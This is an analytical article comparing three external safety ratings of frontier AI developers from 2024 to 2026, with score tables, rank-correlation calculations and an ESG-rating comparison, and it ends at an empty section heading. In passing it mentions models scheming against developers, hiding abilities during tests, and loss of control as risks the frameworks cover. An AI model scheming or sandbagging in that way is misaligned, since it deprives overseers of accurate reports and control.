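# The order of frontier AI developers in external safety ratings, 2024 to 2026

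## The three ratings and the order they produce

An external safety rating is an outsider's published assessment of how an AI developer manages the risks of its models. Three such ratings first appeared in 2024: the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology; the ratings of SaferAI, a French nonprofit with a background in risk management; and AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman ran on his own. All three cover frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, and rank them in much the same order. Anthropic comes first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually follow, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers mostly trail.

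Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, wanted his ratings to fill a gap until governments made their own assessments, as Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Governments have since moved partway toward doing so, and their laws rely on some of the same company documents that the raters read. Regulators, investors and customers therefore have some reason to ask whether the order reflects differences between the companies themselves or, at least partly, differences in their paperwork.

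### What the raters read

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that a framework should also justify why the practices it describes keep risk at an acceptable level. The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a pilot of the first such policy began in September of that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. California's SB-53 now gives these policies some legal weight. As Stelling and colleagues note, it allows fines of up to $1 million when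 a large developer violates its own framework, though what would count as a violation remains unclear.

The other document is the model card, also called a system card, which a developer publishes with a finished model to report that model's capabilities, the tests it went through and the safeguards around it. A framework contains promises about models in general, many of which do not exist yet, so a company can do well on one document and badly on the other.

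Raters use these documents, and whatever else they can find, to score companies on indicators. An indicator is a single item, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release or whether the company pays people who find vulnerabilities in it. The AI Safety Index groups its indicators into domains and grades each domain.

Nearly all of this mainly measures what companies disclose about their practices rather than the practices themselves. Google DeepMind's result in SaferAI's 2025 ratings shows how much the two can differ. Campos told TIME that the company scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the reports did not cover all of the company's safety work. Both statements can be true, because a rater who scores commitments will miss unpublished work.

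### The editions

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its Index. For each edition, its staff compile a file of evidence on every company from public material and a company survey, and a panel of outside experts grades the file. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) came out on 11 December 2024, with 42 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety strategy, governance and accountability, and transparency and communication. The domains have stayed much the same since, but the list of indicators has changed, and the summer 2026 edition has 37.

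SaferAI published its first ratings, covering six companies, on 2 October 2024. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes the method, which scores companies from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong risk management) on three things: how they identify risks, how much risk they tolerate and how they analyse it, and how they mitigate it. SaferAI added internal governance in a later edition. The second edition, published on 17 July 2025, scored frameworks against 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains the new scale, on which 0% means that the framework does not mention the principle and 100% means that the company has put exemplary measures in place. The paper by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, revised in March 2026, extends the scoring to twelve companies, again with 65 criteria, and treats governance as a full dimension.

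AI Lab Watch began in 2024 as an unfunded, unaffiliated project. Stein-Perlman collected actions that developers could take to reduce extreme risks, then used public information to score what each company was doing. In 2025 he replaced the scorecard and redid the content from scratch, as he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. The two versions are therefore better treated as separate ratings than as one series. AI Lab Watch (2025) gives overall percentages as of 13 July 2025. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

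Zhipu AI became Z.ai between the two 2025 editions of the Index. xAI has also changed its name, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* uses the newer one, SpaceXAI. The table uses "xAI", as the Future of Life Institute still did in July 2026.

The Index figures from 2025 and 2026 come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), its winter successor, *AI Safety Index* (2025), and *AI Safety Index* (2026).

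| Edition | Scale | Overall scores, highest first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | 0 to 5 | Anthropic 2.2; Google DeepMind, then OpenAI (both "weak"); Meta and Mistral (both "very weak"); xAI 0 | Chow; TIME |
| AI Safety Index, December 2024 | 0 to 4.3 | Anthropic 2.13; Google DeepMind 1.55; OpenAI 1.32; Z.ai 1.11; xAI 0.75; Meta 0.65 | Future of Life Institute |
| AI Lab Watch, 13 July 2025 | 0 to 100% | Anthropic 27; Google DeepMind 21; OpenAI 17; Meta 5; xAI 3; Microsoft 3; DeepSeek 1 | AI Lab Watch |
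| SaferAI, July 2025 | 0 to 100% | Anthropic 35; OpenAI 33; Meta 22; Google DeepMind 20; xAI 18 | TIME |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2025 | 0 to 4.3 | Anthropic 2.64; OpenAI 2.10; Google DeepMind 1.76; xAI 1.23; Meta 1.06; Z.ai 0.62; DeepSeek 0.37 | Future of Life Institute |
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | 0 to 4.3 | Anthropic 2.67; OpenAI 2.31; Google DeepMind 2.08; xAI 1.17; Z.ai 1.12; Meta 1.10; DeepSeek 1.02; Alibaba Cloud 0.98 | Future of Life Institute |
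| SaferAI, March 2026 | 0 to 100% | Anthropic 34 (highest of twelve); median 18; Cohere 8 (lowest) | Stelling and colleagues |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 0 to 4.3 | Anthropic 2.66; OpenAI 2.28; Google DeepMind 2.01; Meta 1.32; Z.ai 0.88; Alibaba Cloud 0.87; xAI 0.65; DeepSeek 0.47; Mistral 0.33 | Future of Life Institute |

The Index uses the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 a C. A company's place within one edition of a rating is safer to interpret than the change in its score between editions. SaferAI told TIME that its method had become more detailed between 2024 and 2025, and that this accounts for some of the differences in scores. The Index has also changed its indicators and panel members.

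### What holds and what moves

Anthropic is first in all eight rows. Its margin varies from 2 percentage points over OpenAI in SaferAI's 2025 ratings to 0.58 grade points over Google DeepMind in the first Index. Other developers scored higher in some categories. In December 2024, xAI and Z.ai both earned a C for transparency and communication, where Anthropic got a D+. In the summer 2026 Index, OpenAI leads in risk assessment. Stein-Perlman scored Google DeepMind above Anthropic in three of his seven categories: preventing models from scheming against their developers, preparing for extreme security threats, and planning.

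Even first place does not mean a good result. No company has ever scored above a C+ overall in the Index, and Anthropic's best percentages are 35 from SaferAI and 27 from AI Lab Watch. A ranking only compares companies with one another, so the order can stay the same while every company gets worse. The order at the top held even as the leading companies weakened their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the panel for the latest Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. These companies still took the top four places.

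Google DeepMind and OpenAI have swapped second and third place. In late 2024 both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. In the institute's Index the gap was widest in current harms, where Google DeepMind scored 2.50 and OpenAI 1.68. That domain included results from tests of the companies' models, and the reviewers criticised OpenAI's models as particularly easy to trick into breaking their rules. By July 2025 OpenAI had moved ahead in both ratings, and the institute titled its press release *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Google DeepMind's Index score had risen from 1.55 to 1.76, but OpenAI's had risen much more.

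The three ratings date from that same week. AI Lab Watch was current to 13 July, and the other two came out on 17 July. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman ranked Google DeepMind second, with 21% to OpenAI's 17%. The Index panel ranked it third. SaferAI ranked it fourth, behind Meta, although Semafor reports that Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta nine months earlier. Google DeepMind can hardly have changed in four days, so its rank depended on what each rater chose to count.

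Meta and xAI have moved the most. Meta came last of six in the first Index and fourth of nine in the latest, and its score rose in every edition. Its SaferAI rating rose from 14% to 22%. xAI's SaferAI rating started at zero and reached 18% in July 2025. In the Index, xAI rose from fifth to fourth, stayed there for two editions, and then fell to seventh. In the edition that ranked it seventh, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

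Some of these changes in rank reflect small differences in score. In the winter 2025 Index, the five companies from fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other, while 0.91 points separated third place from fourth. A slightly more generous reviewer could have changed the order of the lower five but could hardly have moved one of them into the top three. The gap between third and fourth was 0.21 points in December 2024, 0.53 in summer 2025, 0.91 in winter 2025 and 0.69 in summer 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the winter edition, also described the top performers as pulling away. The Index therefore supports a division between the top three and the rest better than it supports any exact order below third place. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings fit this division less well, with Meta 2 points above Google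 DeepMind and xAI 2 points below it.

The Chinese developers' low standing rests on less evidence than the rest of the order. It comes almost entirely from the Index, and the only other score is the 1% that AI Lab Watch gave DeepSeek. SaferAI's later work covers companies that have published frameworks, and none of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese. All three ratings can be compared only on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the five companies that appear in each.

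### Two explanations

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that the companies really differ. Some developers test their models more thoroughly, protect them better and give their safety staff more authority, and careful raters will notice. The raters also use different methods: SaferAI scores policies against a long list of criteria, the institute asks a panel for its judgement, and Stein-Perlman weighted a checklist of actions by his own views. On this account, an order that all three methods produce is probably not a mistake, because mistakes peculiar to one method should not recur in the others.

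That argument holds only if the ratings are reasonably independent, and there are reasons to doubt that. AI Lab Watch used public information, SaferAI reads the published frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute took most of its 2024 evidence from publicly accessible material. The Institute also named SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch as two of the most comprehensive projects related to its own. If a framework makes a company look more careful than it is, every rater who relies on it will err in the same direction. The three ratings would then provide less evidence than three independent ones, and the order might largely reflect how much each company writes and how well.

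xAI's early scores show why the second account deserves to be taken seriously. Campos explained the zero of October 2024 to Chow by the fact that xAI had barely published anything about risk management, and he hoped that it would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update the grade. By the following July the company had 18%. Perhaps xAI had become more careful in those nine months, or perhaps it had mainly put a policy on paper. A rating of written policies cannot tell these apart. There is a similar difficulty with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, none of which has published a framework. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that the ratings of all three largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment, and whatever a company does because a regulator requires it may never appear in a voluntary policy document.

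Both explanations can be true at once. A company that runs serious tests has results to publish, so disclosure and practice should be somewhat correlated, and a document that three raters share may well be accurate. In that case, the raters' agreement would be weaker evidence for the order than it seems, but the order could still be right. Real differences in practice could explain most of the gap between the top three companies and the rest, while disclosure explains most of the order further down.

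The two accounts predict different results from evidence that the developers did not write, such as outside tests of the models or checks on whether a company kept a promise. If the differences between developers are real, this evidence should produce roughly the same order. If the order comes mainly from the raters using the same documents, it should weaken or disappear. A match would be hard to attribute to those shared documents, but a mismatch would not quite settle the question, because a test of how a model responds to harmful requests measures something narrower than how a company manages risk.

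## How closely the ratings agree

The three ratings from July 2025 are only days apart, so they can be compared directly. The table ranks the five companies that all three cover, and its last column adds up each company's three ranks.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
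| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

The three raters agree on which company ranks higher in seven of the ten possible pairs among the five companies. All three put Anthropic above the other four, OpenAI above Meta and xAI, and Google DeepMind above xAI. They disagree on the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Meta and xAI.

### Two ratings at a time

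Spearman's rank correlation is a number that measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If n is the number of companies and D is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks, the correlation is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)). For five companies, this simplifies to 1 − D/20.

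The Index and SaferAI gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same ranks. They differed by one place on Google DeepMind, two on Meta and one on xAI. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. The correlation is 0.8 between the Index and AI Lab Watch, where the squares add up to 4, and 0.7 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, where they add up to 6.

With only five companies, correlations this high occur quite often by chance. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those correlate with any given order at 0.7 or higher. A random order would therefore reach 0.7 about 12% of the time and 0.8 about 7% of the time. No pair of ratings is statistically significant on its own at the usual 5% threshold.

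### All three together

Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more orderings, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the raters agree, one company gets all the low ranks and another gets all the high ones, so the rank sums in the last column of the table are far apart, and they move closer together as the raters disagree more. With m raters and n companies, W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each rank sum and the average rank sum.

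The rank sums are 3, 7, 9, 12 and 14, and their average is 9. Their distances from the average are −6, −2, 0, 3 and 5. The squares of these distances are 36, 4, 0, 9 and 25, which add up to S = 74, so W = 12 × 74 / (9 × 120), or 0.82. Complete agreement would have produced rank sums of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and an S of 90, so the actual S is 82% of the maximum.

The agreement is a little weaker than a W of 0.82 makes it sound. W is the average of the three pairwise correlations, here 0.73, converted to a different scale. Three raters who ordered the companies at random would get an average W of about 0.33, not 0, because three orderings cannot all be opposites of one another.

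Three random orderings would still be unlikely to match this well. If the Index order stays fixed, the other two raters can produce 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations of orders. W is 0.82 or more in 217 of them, or about 1.5%.

Most of that result depends on Anthropic. Without Anthropic, the rank sums of the other four companies are 4, 6, 9 and 11, with an average of 7.5. S falls to 29, and W = 12 × 29 / (9 × 60), or 0.64. The pairwise correlations fall to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Of the 576 possible combinations, 85 agree at least this well, so the probability of this much agreement by chance is about 15%.

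The July 2025 ratings provide much better evidence that Anthropic belongs at the top than for the order of the other four companies. The raters may still agree to some extent about those four. Removing a company that all three put first is bound to lower W, and a test on four companies will miss anything short of very strong agreement.

### How far to trust the number

A small change in one score can change W considerably. If SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind three percentage points higher in July 2025, the company would have ranked third and W would have risen to 0.91. Three more points for OpenAI instead would have put it first and lowered W to 0.76. Errors of that size are quite possible. Stelling and colleagues report that SaferAI scores individual criteria in steps of 10 points near the ends of the scale and 25 in the middle, and they acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree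 about where a passage falls on it.

W also depends on the date of the ratings. In the summer 2026 Index, Meta is ahead of xAI. Using that edition instead of the 2025 one gives rank sums of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 15 and raises W to 0.89. This may not mean that the raters agree more, because the calculation compares the Index's 2026 ratings with AI Lab Watch's from July 2025. Stelling and colleagues' scores from March 2026 do not remove the mismatch. They leave the five companies in the order SaferAI gave them in July 2025, and their Anthropic score is for a policy from May 2025. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. It seems reasonable to say only that W is around 0.8 or 0.9.

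A low probability of chance agreement also doesn't show why the raters agree. The test compares the actual orders with those expected if each rater ordered the companies at random, independently of the others. Rejecting that possibility shows only that the orders are related. Real differences between the companies could explain that, and so could shared documents. If two raters had copied the third, there would be only one independent opinion, but W would still be 1 and the probability of such a match by chance would be 1 in 14,400.

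### Who rates whom

The five shared companies make up less than a third of those the three projects have rated. The next table combines the summer 2026 Index, SaferAI's March 2026 scores and the July 2025 version of AI Lab Watch.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes |
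| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Only in October 2024 | No |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA | No | Yes | No |

The Chinese developers have no published frameworks for SaferAI to score, so their absence from its column does not mean they scored low. Stelling and colleagues note that Z.ai promised a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but did not publish it. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made that promise.

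Coverage also affects the statistics. Adding DeepSeek to the five shared companies raises the correlation between the July 2025 Index and AI Lab Watch from 0.8 to 0.89 because both put it last, even though they disagree about the other companies as much as before.

The Chinese companies do not always rank at the bottom of the Index. Z.ai has ranked from fourth of six to sixth of seven, and in summer 2026 both it and Alibaba Cloud scored above xAI. The Future of Life Institute warned in 2025 that its method might lower the Chinese companies' scores. The method rewards self-governance and information sharing, which the institute considers far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and language barriers may have affected how well its staff could assess the evidence. In 2026 the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. That may help, but no other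 rating covers enough Chinese companies to check whether it does.

The Index has had four editions, but each new one adds much less support for the order than a new rater would. The five shared companies came in the same order in summer and winter 2025, a rank correlation of 1, but the same organisation produced both editions. Of the 37 indicators in the summer 2026 edition, 35 come from the edition before, and four of its seven reviewers had already graded the companies in summer 2025. If the indicators favour a certain kind of company, or a reviewer has a lasting impression of one, the next edition will probably repeat the error. This continuity does make the Index better at tracking change within a company.

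### A comparison with investment ratings

Investors have faced a similar problem for decades with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading agencies' ratings of 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. The agencies agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

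Berg and colleagues give two reasons for the contrast. A credit rating estimates the probability that a borrower will default, which is fairly well defined, while people with different values disagree about what good environmental or social performance is. Credit raters also work from financial accounts, whose standards have converged over a century, whereas ESG reporting is young, often voluntary, and leaves companies broad discretion over what they report.

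As with ESG ratings, there is no agreed quantity called "safety practice" that a rater could estimate and later check against events, and much of the reporting is voluntary. Still, AI safety raters seem to agree more than ESG raters do. Berg and colleagues used Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves and so take account of the gaps between companies. For the five shared companies in July 2025, the Pearson correlation is 0.86 between the Index and SaferAI, 0.92 between the Index and AI Lab Watch, and 0.68 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. The first two are higher than any correlation in the ESG data.

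I would not read much into that difference, because five companies are too few for a precise estimate and these five have unusually different scores. On AI Lab Watch, Anthropic scored nine times as high as xAI. With gaps that large, raters can disagree about every close case and their ratings can still correlate highly. A sample of 924 companies contains many more close cases. Even so, the high correlations are a little surprising for something so loosely defined, and they are one reason to look for errors that the raters share.

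*Aggregate Confusion* is more useful here for its account of why raters disagree. Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators from the six agencies into 64 categories, estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category, and divided the disagreement among three sources:

- Scope: the raters consider different things. One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- Measurement: the raters consider the same thing but use different indicators for it. One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
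- Weight: the raters differ over how much each thing should count.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This tendency, which they call a rater effect or halo effect, explained 15% of the variation in category scores. It makes ESG ratings differ more, since each agency has its own general opinion of a company. If the AI raters all started with the same opinion of Anthropic, it would make their ratings more alike.

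### Why the raters disagree

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of the three disputed pairs, swap places mainly because the ratings differ in scope. None of AI Lab Watch's seven categories covered corporate governance or models' performance on present-day safety tests. The Index grades both, and OpenAI did better than Google DeepMind on both in summer 2025. The two ratings agree more in the areas they share than their totals suggest. Both had OpenAI ahead in risk assessment. Google DeepMind was ahead in the Index's existential safety domain, which covers research and planning for extreme risks, and in AI Lab Watch's separate categories for research and planning. A rough average of only three Index domains (risk assessment, existential safety and information sharing) would also put Google DeepMind slightly ahead of OpenAI, but the letter grades are too coarse for so small a lead to mean much.

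Google DeepMind would still lead OpenAI, by about 20% to 15%, if all seven AI Lab Watch categories counted equally, so the category weights do not explain why the two companies swap places.

Category weights matter much more for Meta and xAI. On AI Lab Watch, the two companies had identical scores in five categories. Meta also got 28% for boosting safety research and 0% for sharing information about risks, while xAI got the reverse. Stein-Perlman gave research 14% of the total weight and information sharing 8%, so Meta finished ahead, by 5% to 3%. With equal weights, they would have tied. In the Index, information sharing is one of six equally weighted domains, or about 17% of the overall score, and xAI's C+ there against Meta's D helped xAI finish ahead. Differences in what the ratings cover also contributed, since xAI had the better grade for governance too.

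Scope also explains why SaferAI's rating of Google DeepMind and Meta differs from the other two ratings, because SaferAI scored only the companies' written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues themselves give this explanation. The Index allows a partial check because it grades frameworks as a separate domain. In summer 2025 Google DeepMind and Meta both got a D+ in that domain, although Google DeepMind was 0.70 grade points ahead overall. The check is only partial because the Index's panel had SaferAI's assessment available when grading.

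SaferAI's ratings agreed more closely with the Index when their scope was broader. In 2024, SaferAI also considered model cards and published research, and its order of the five companies had a correlation of 0.9 with that year's Index. After SaferAI narrowed its scope, the correlation was 0.7. The narrower scope may not be the whole cause, because the companies and the Index had also changed.

Differences in measurement, the largest source of disagreement among ESG raters, are hard to see in the overall order of AI developers but clear in the scores for individual categories. All three AI raters assess how companies analyse risk. The Index looks at the tests a company has actually run, and in summer 2025 its reviewers gave xAI an F for risk assessment. AI Lab Watch gave it 1%. SaferAI looked at what the company's policy says about analysing risk, and gave xAI 31%, the same as Google DeepMind.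 Much of that score came from the 57% xAI got for setting a risk tolerance (a stated limit on how much risk the company will accept), according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a sheet of SaferAI's detailed scores. Anthropic got 7% for risk tolerance and had the lowest risk analysis score of the five, at 26%, though it came first for risk assessment in both the Index and AI Lab Watch. Anthropic also scored lower than Meta in SaferAI's scores for identifying risks, with 28% to Meta's 33%, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025).

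One could also call this a difference of scope, if written limits and completed tests are separate things rather than two measures of one thing. Berg and colleagues faced the same difficulty and checked that their results held when they sorted the indicators into different categories. Three AI ratings of five companies provide too little data for percentages like theirs. But the raters agree much more about Anthropic's overall position than about how well it analyses risk. SaferAI put it first only because Anthropic's scores for treating and governing risk made up for the rest.

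## Scoring the companies' written safety frameworks

Since 2025 SaferAI has scored only companies' published safety frameworks. This makes its ratings the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can read the frameworks and decide whether a score seems fair. Its ranking is also the least conventional of the three, with Meta slightly above Google DeepMind.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

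The March 2026 edition covers the twelve companies that promised a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 and then published one, the same twelve that METR lists. SaferAI took its criteria from its earlier work on risk management, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It calls these criteria an aspirational benchmark. Some of the low scores therefore come from judging AI companies by the standards of much older industries.

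There are 65 criteria in four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: whether the company covers the known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: whether it states how much risk it will accept, and turns that into thresholds for what a model can do and how good the safeguards must then be.
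- Risk treatment: security, safeguards against misuse, measures against losing control of a model, and monitoring after release.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions about risk, who can challenge them, who audits the company, and what it tells outsiders.

The weights within a dimension are unequal. Covering the known risks is worth 5% of the total score, while several governance criteria are worth less than 1% each.

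Each criterion has a checklist, and the possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A score of 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thinks distinguishing silence from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling policies. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. On some criteria, a company can earn credit in another way, such as having outsiders verify its safeguards instead of proving their strength itself.

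One researcher gave the first scores for identification, analysis and treatment, and a second did the same for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies. SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, usually with the passages it relied on and a suggestion for improvement. These explanations total more than 100,000 words and cover a little over 100 pages of company policy.

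### One criterion, two companies

One criterion on the checklist is whether the framework clearly and explicitly defines the company's risk tolerance in each area of risk it covers. A description in words is enough.

Meta got 75%. Its framework lists six catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. SaferAI accepted the list as a statement of tolerance, but suggested that Meta could say how much damage counts as widespread and should express its tolerance in terms of probability and severity.

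Google DeepMind scored 10%. Its framework sets Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches one of these levels when it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", but the framework does not define "severe". It also sets no acceptable level for misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, on the grounds that this part of the policy is still exploratory.

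Meta's list shows outsiders more about what the company is trying to prevent, but the difference may not deserve 65 points. SaferAI's notes describe the tolerance as implicit in both frameworks, although the checklist calls for an explicit one. Another scorer could reasonably have given Meta 50%, or given Google DeepMind 25%, the score for a partially addressed subject.

The choice matters because this criterion has more weight than the average of the 65. Risk analysis is 25% of the total, setting a tolerance is 35% of risk analysis, defining the tolerance is 80% of that, and this criterion is a third of the definition, so it is worth about 2.3% of the total. A difference of 65 points on it moves the overall scores 1.5 points apart, which is more than Meta's 1-point overall lead over Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind had scored 50% here, the two companies would have been practically level.

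### The results

The table gives SaferAI's scores from March 2026, in percent.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
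| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |

No company reaches 50% in any dimension. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. The companies could therefore improve considerably, at least in their written frameworks, by borrowing from one another.

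OpenAI leads in identification and analysis, and Anthropic leads in treatment and governance. Anthropic ranks first overall because of its governance score. On the other three dimensions alone, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. Anthropic's policy provides for a dedicated officer to carry it out, an anonymous way for staff to report violations, and safety reports to a trust outside the board of directors. OpenAI describes the risks themselves better. For instance, it divides loss of control into several problems, including models that hide their abilities during tests.

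A 1-point lead means very little on this scale. One 25-point step on the most heavily weighted criterion changes a company's total by 1.25 points, which is more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Even if scorers were typically off by only 10 points on each criterion, and these errors were unrelated, a company's total under SaferAI's weights would typically be off by about 1.5 points, and the difference between two companies by about 2.

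In SaferAI's ratings, moving Meta and OpenAI by one step each on a single criterion changes which of them leads the risk analysis dimension. OpenAI leads by 28% to 27% in the summary of the results, but Meta leads by 30% to 25% in the detailed table. The whole discrepancy comes from the criterion on halting development when safeguards are inadequate. On that criterion, the table gives Meta 75% and OpenAI 25%, but SaferAI's discussion of the results gives both 50%. Presumably SaferAI revised the scores and did not update the table.

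It therefore seems best to treat Anthropic and OpenAI as tied, with Meta and Google DeepMind tied some way behind. The 12-point gap between OpenAI and Meta is too large for scoring errors of this kind to explain. xAI's position below Google DeepMind is less certain, because only 4 points separate them.

### What happened when SaferAI read less

SaferAI rated the same companies on all their public documents in October 2024 and on their frameworks alone in July 2025, which is something like a natural experiment. Google DeepMind fell from second to fourth, behind OpenAI and Meta, as would be expected if its earlier rank had depended on documents outside its framework.

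SaferAI gives three reasons for the change:

- A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a model card or research paper may only record what a company did once.
- Some companies publish far more than others, so counting everything could favour the larger ones.
- Model cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which makes consistent scoring difficult.

These are good reasons for an assessment of commitments, but they mean that a company gets no credit for work it has done unless its framework mentions it. SaferAI gives the example of open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers in a model without a fixed list. Anthropic described doing this in 2022, but its framework does not include it. SaferAI gives no credit because the practice may have been an experiment that Anthropic later dropped. That caution is fair, but it could penalise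 a company that still does the work.

The frameworks changed as well, so this is not a clean experiment. Semafor reports that the frameworks SaferAI read in July 2025 were published that same year. Meta's and xAI's first appeared in February 2025, and OpenAI replaced its own in April. SaferAI had also adopted more detailed criteria and had begun scoring governance, on which Google DeepMind now scores lowest of the five companies that all three ratings cover.

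The individual scores suggest that several of these changes mattered. Anthropic fell from 2.2 out of 5 in 2024, equivalent to 44%, to 35%. Google DeepMind also fell, from 28% to 20% if its 2024 score was exactly twice Meta's. Meta and xAI both rose. Anthropic and Google DeepMind plausibly lost credit for their other publications when the scope narrowed, while Meta and xAI gained because they now had a framework to score. This explanation fits OpenAI less well. It also publishes model cards, but its score did not fall, perhaps because its new framework made up for the lost credit.

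Meta passed Google DeepMind because its score rose from 14% to 22% while Google DeepMind's fell from 28% to 20%. On these figures, either change alone would have left Google DeepMind ahead.

Part of Google DeepMind's fall may have come from changes to its framework rather than from SaferAI's scope. SaferAI says three changes since the first version lowered the company's score. Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on the rest of the industry adopting them, removed a target date for implementing the framework, and replaced a fixed schedule for testing models with a promise to test them regularly.

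Scores for later revisions show roughly how much such edits matter. Google DeepMind and xAI both published new versions after July 2025, and SaferAI still assessed only the written frameworks. Google DeepMind removed the names of the councils responsible for safety decisions and some of the detail from its capability thresholds. xAI dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's total score stayed at 20%, and xAI's fell from 18% to 16%. If such edits usually affect scores this little, most of Google DeepMind's earlier fall probably came from the new scope and criteria.

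SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, but some detailed scores changed more than the frameworks' new wording seems to justify, which weakens that comparison. xAI's score for risk tolerance dropped from 57% to 13%, although SaferAI does not list risk tolerance among the parts weakened in the new version. Google DeepMind's risk analysis score fell from 31% to 21% while its total stayed the same, so its scores elsewhere must have risen even as its framework became vaguer. Some rescoring seems likely, and the small changes in the totals may be the result of larger ones that cancelled out.

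### Why Meta comes out ahead of Google DeepMind

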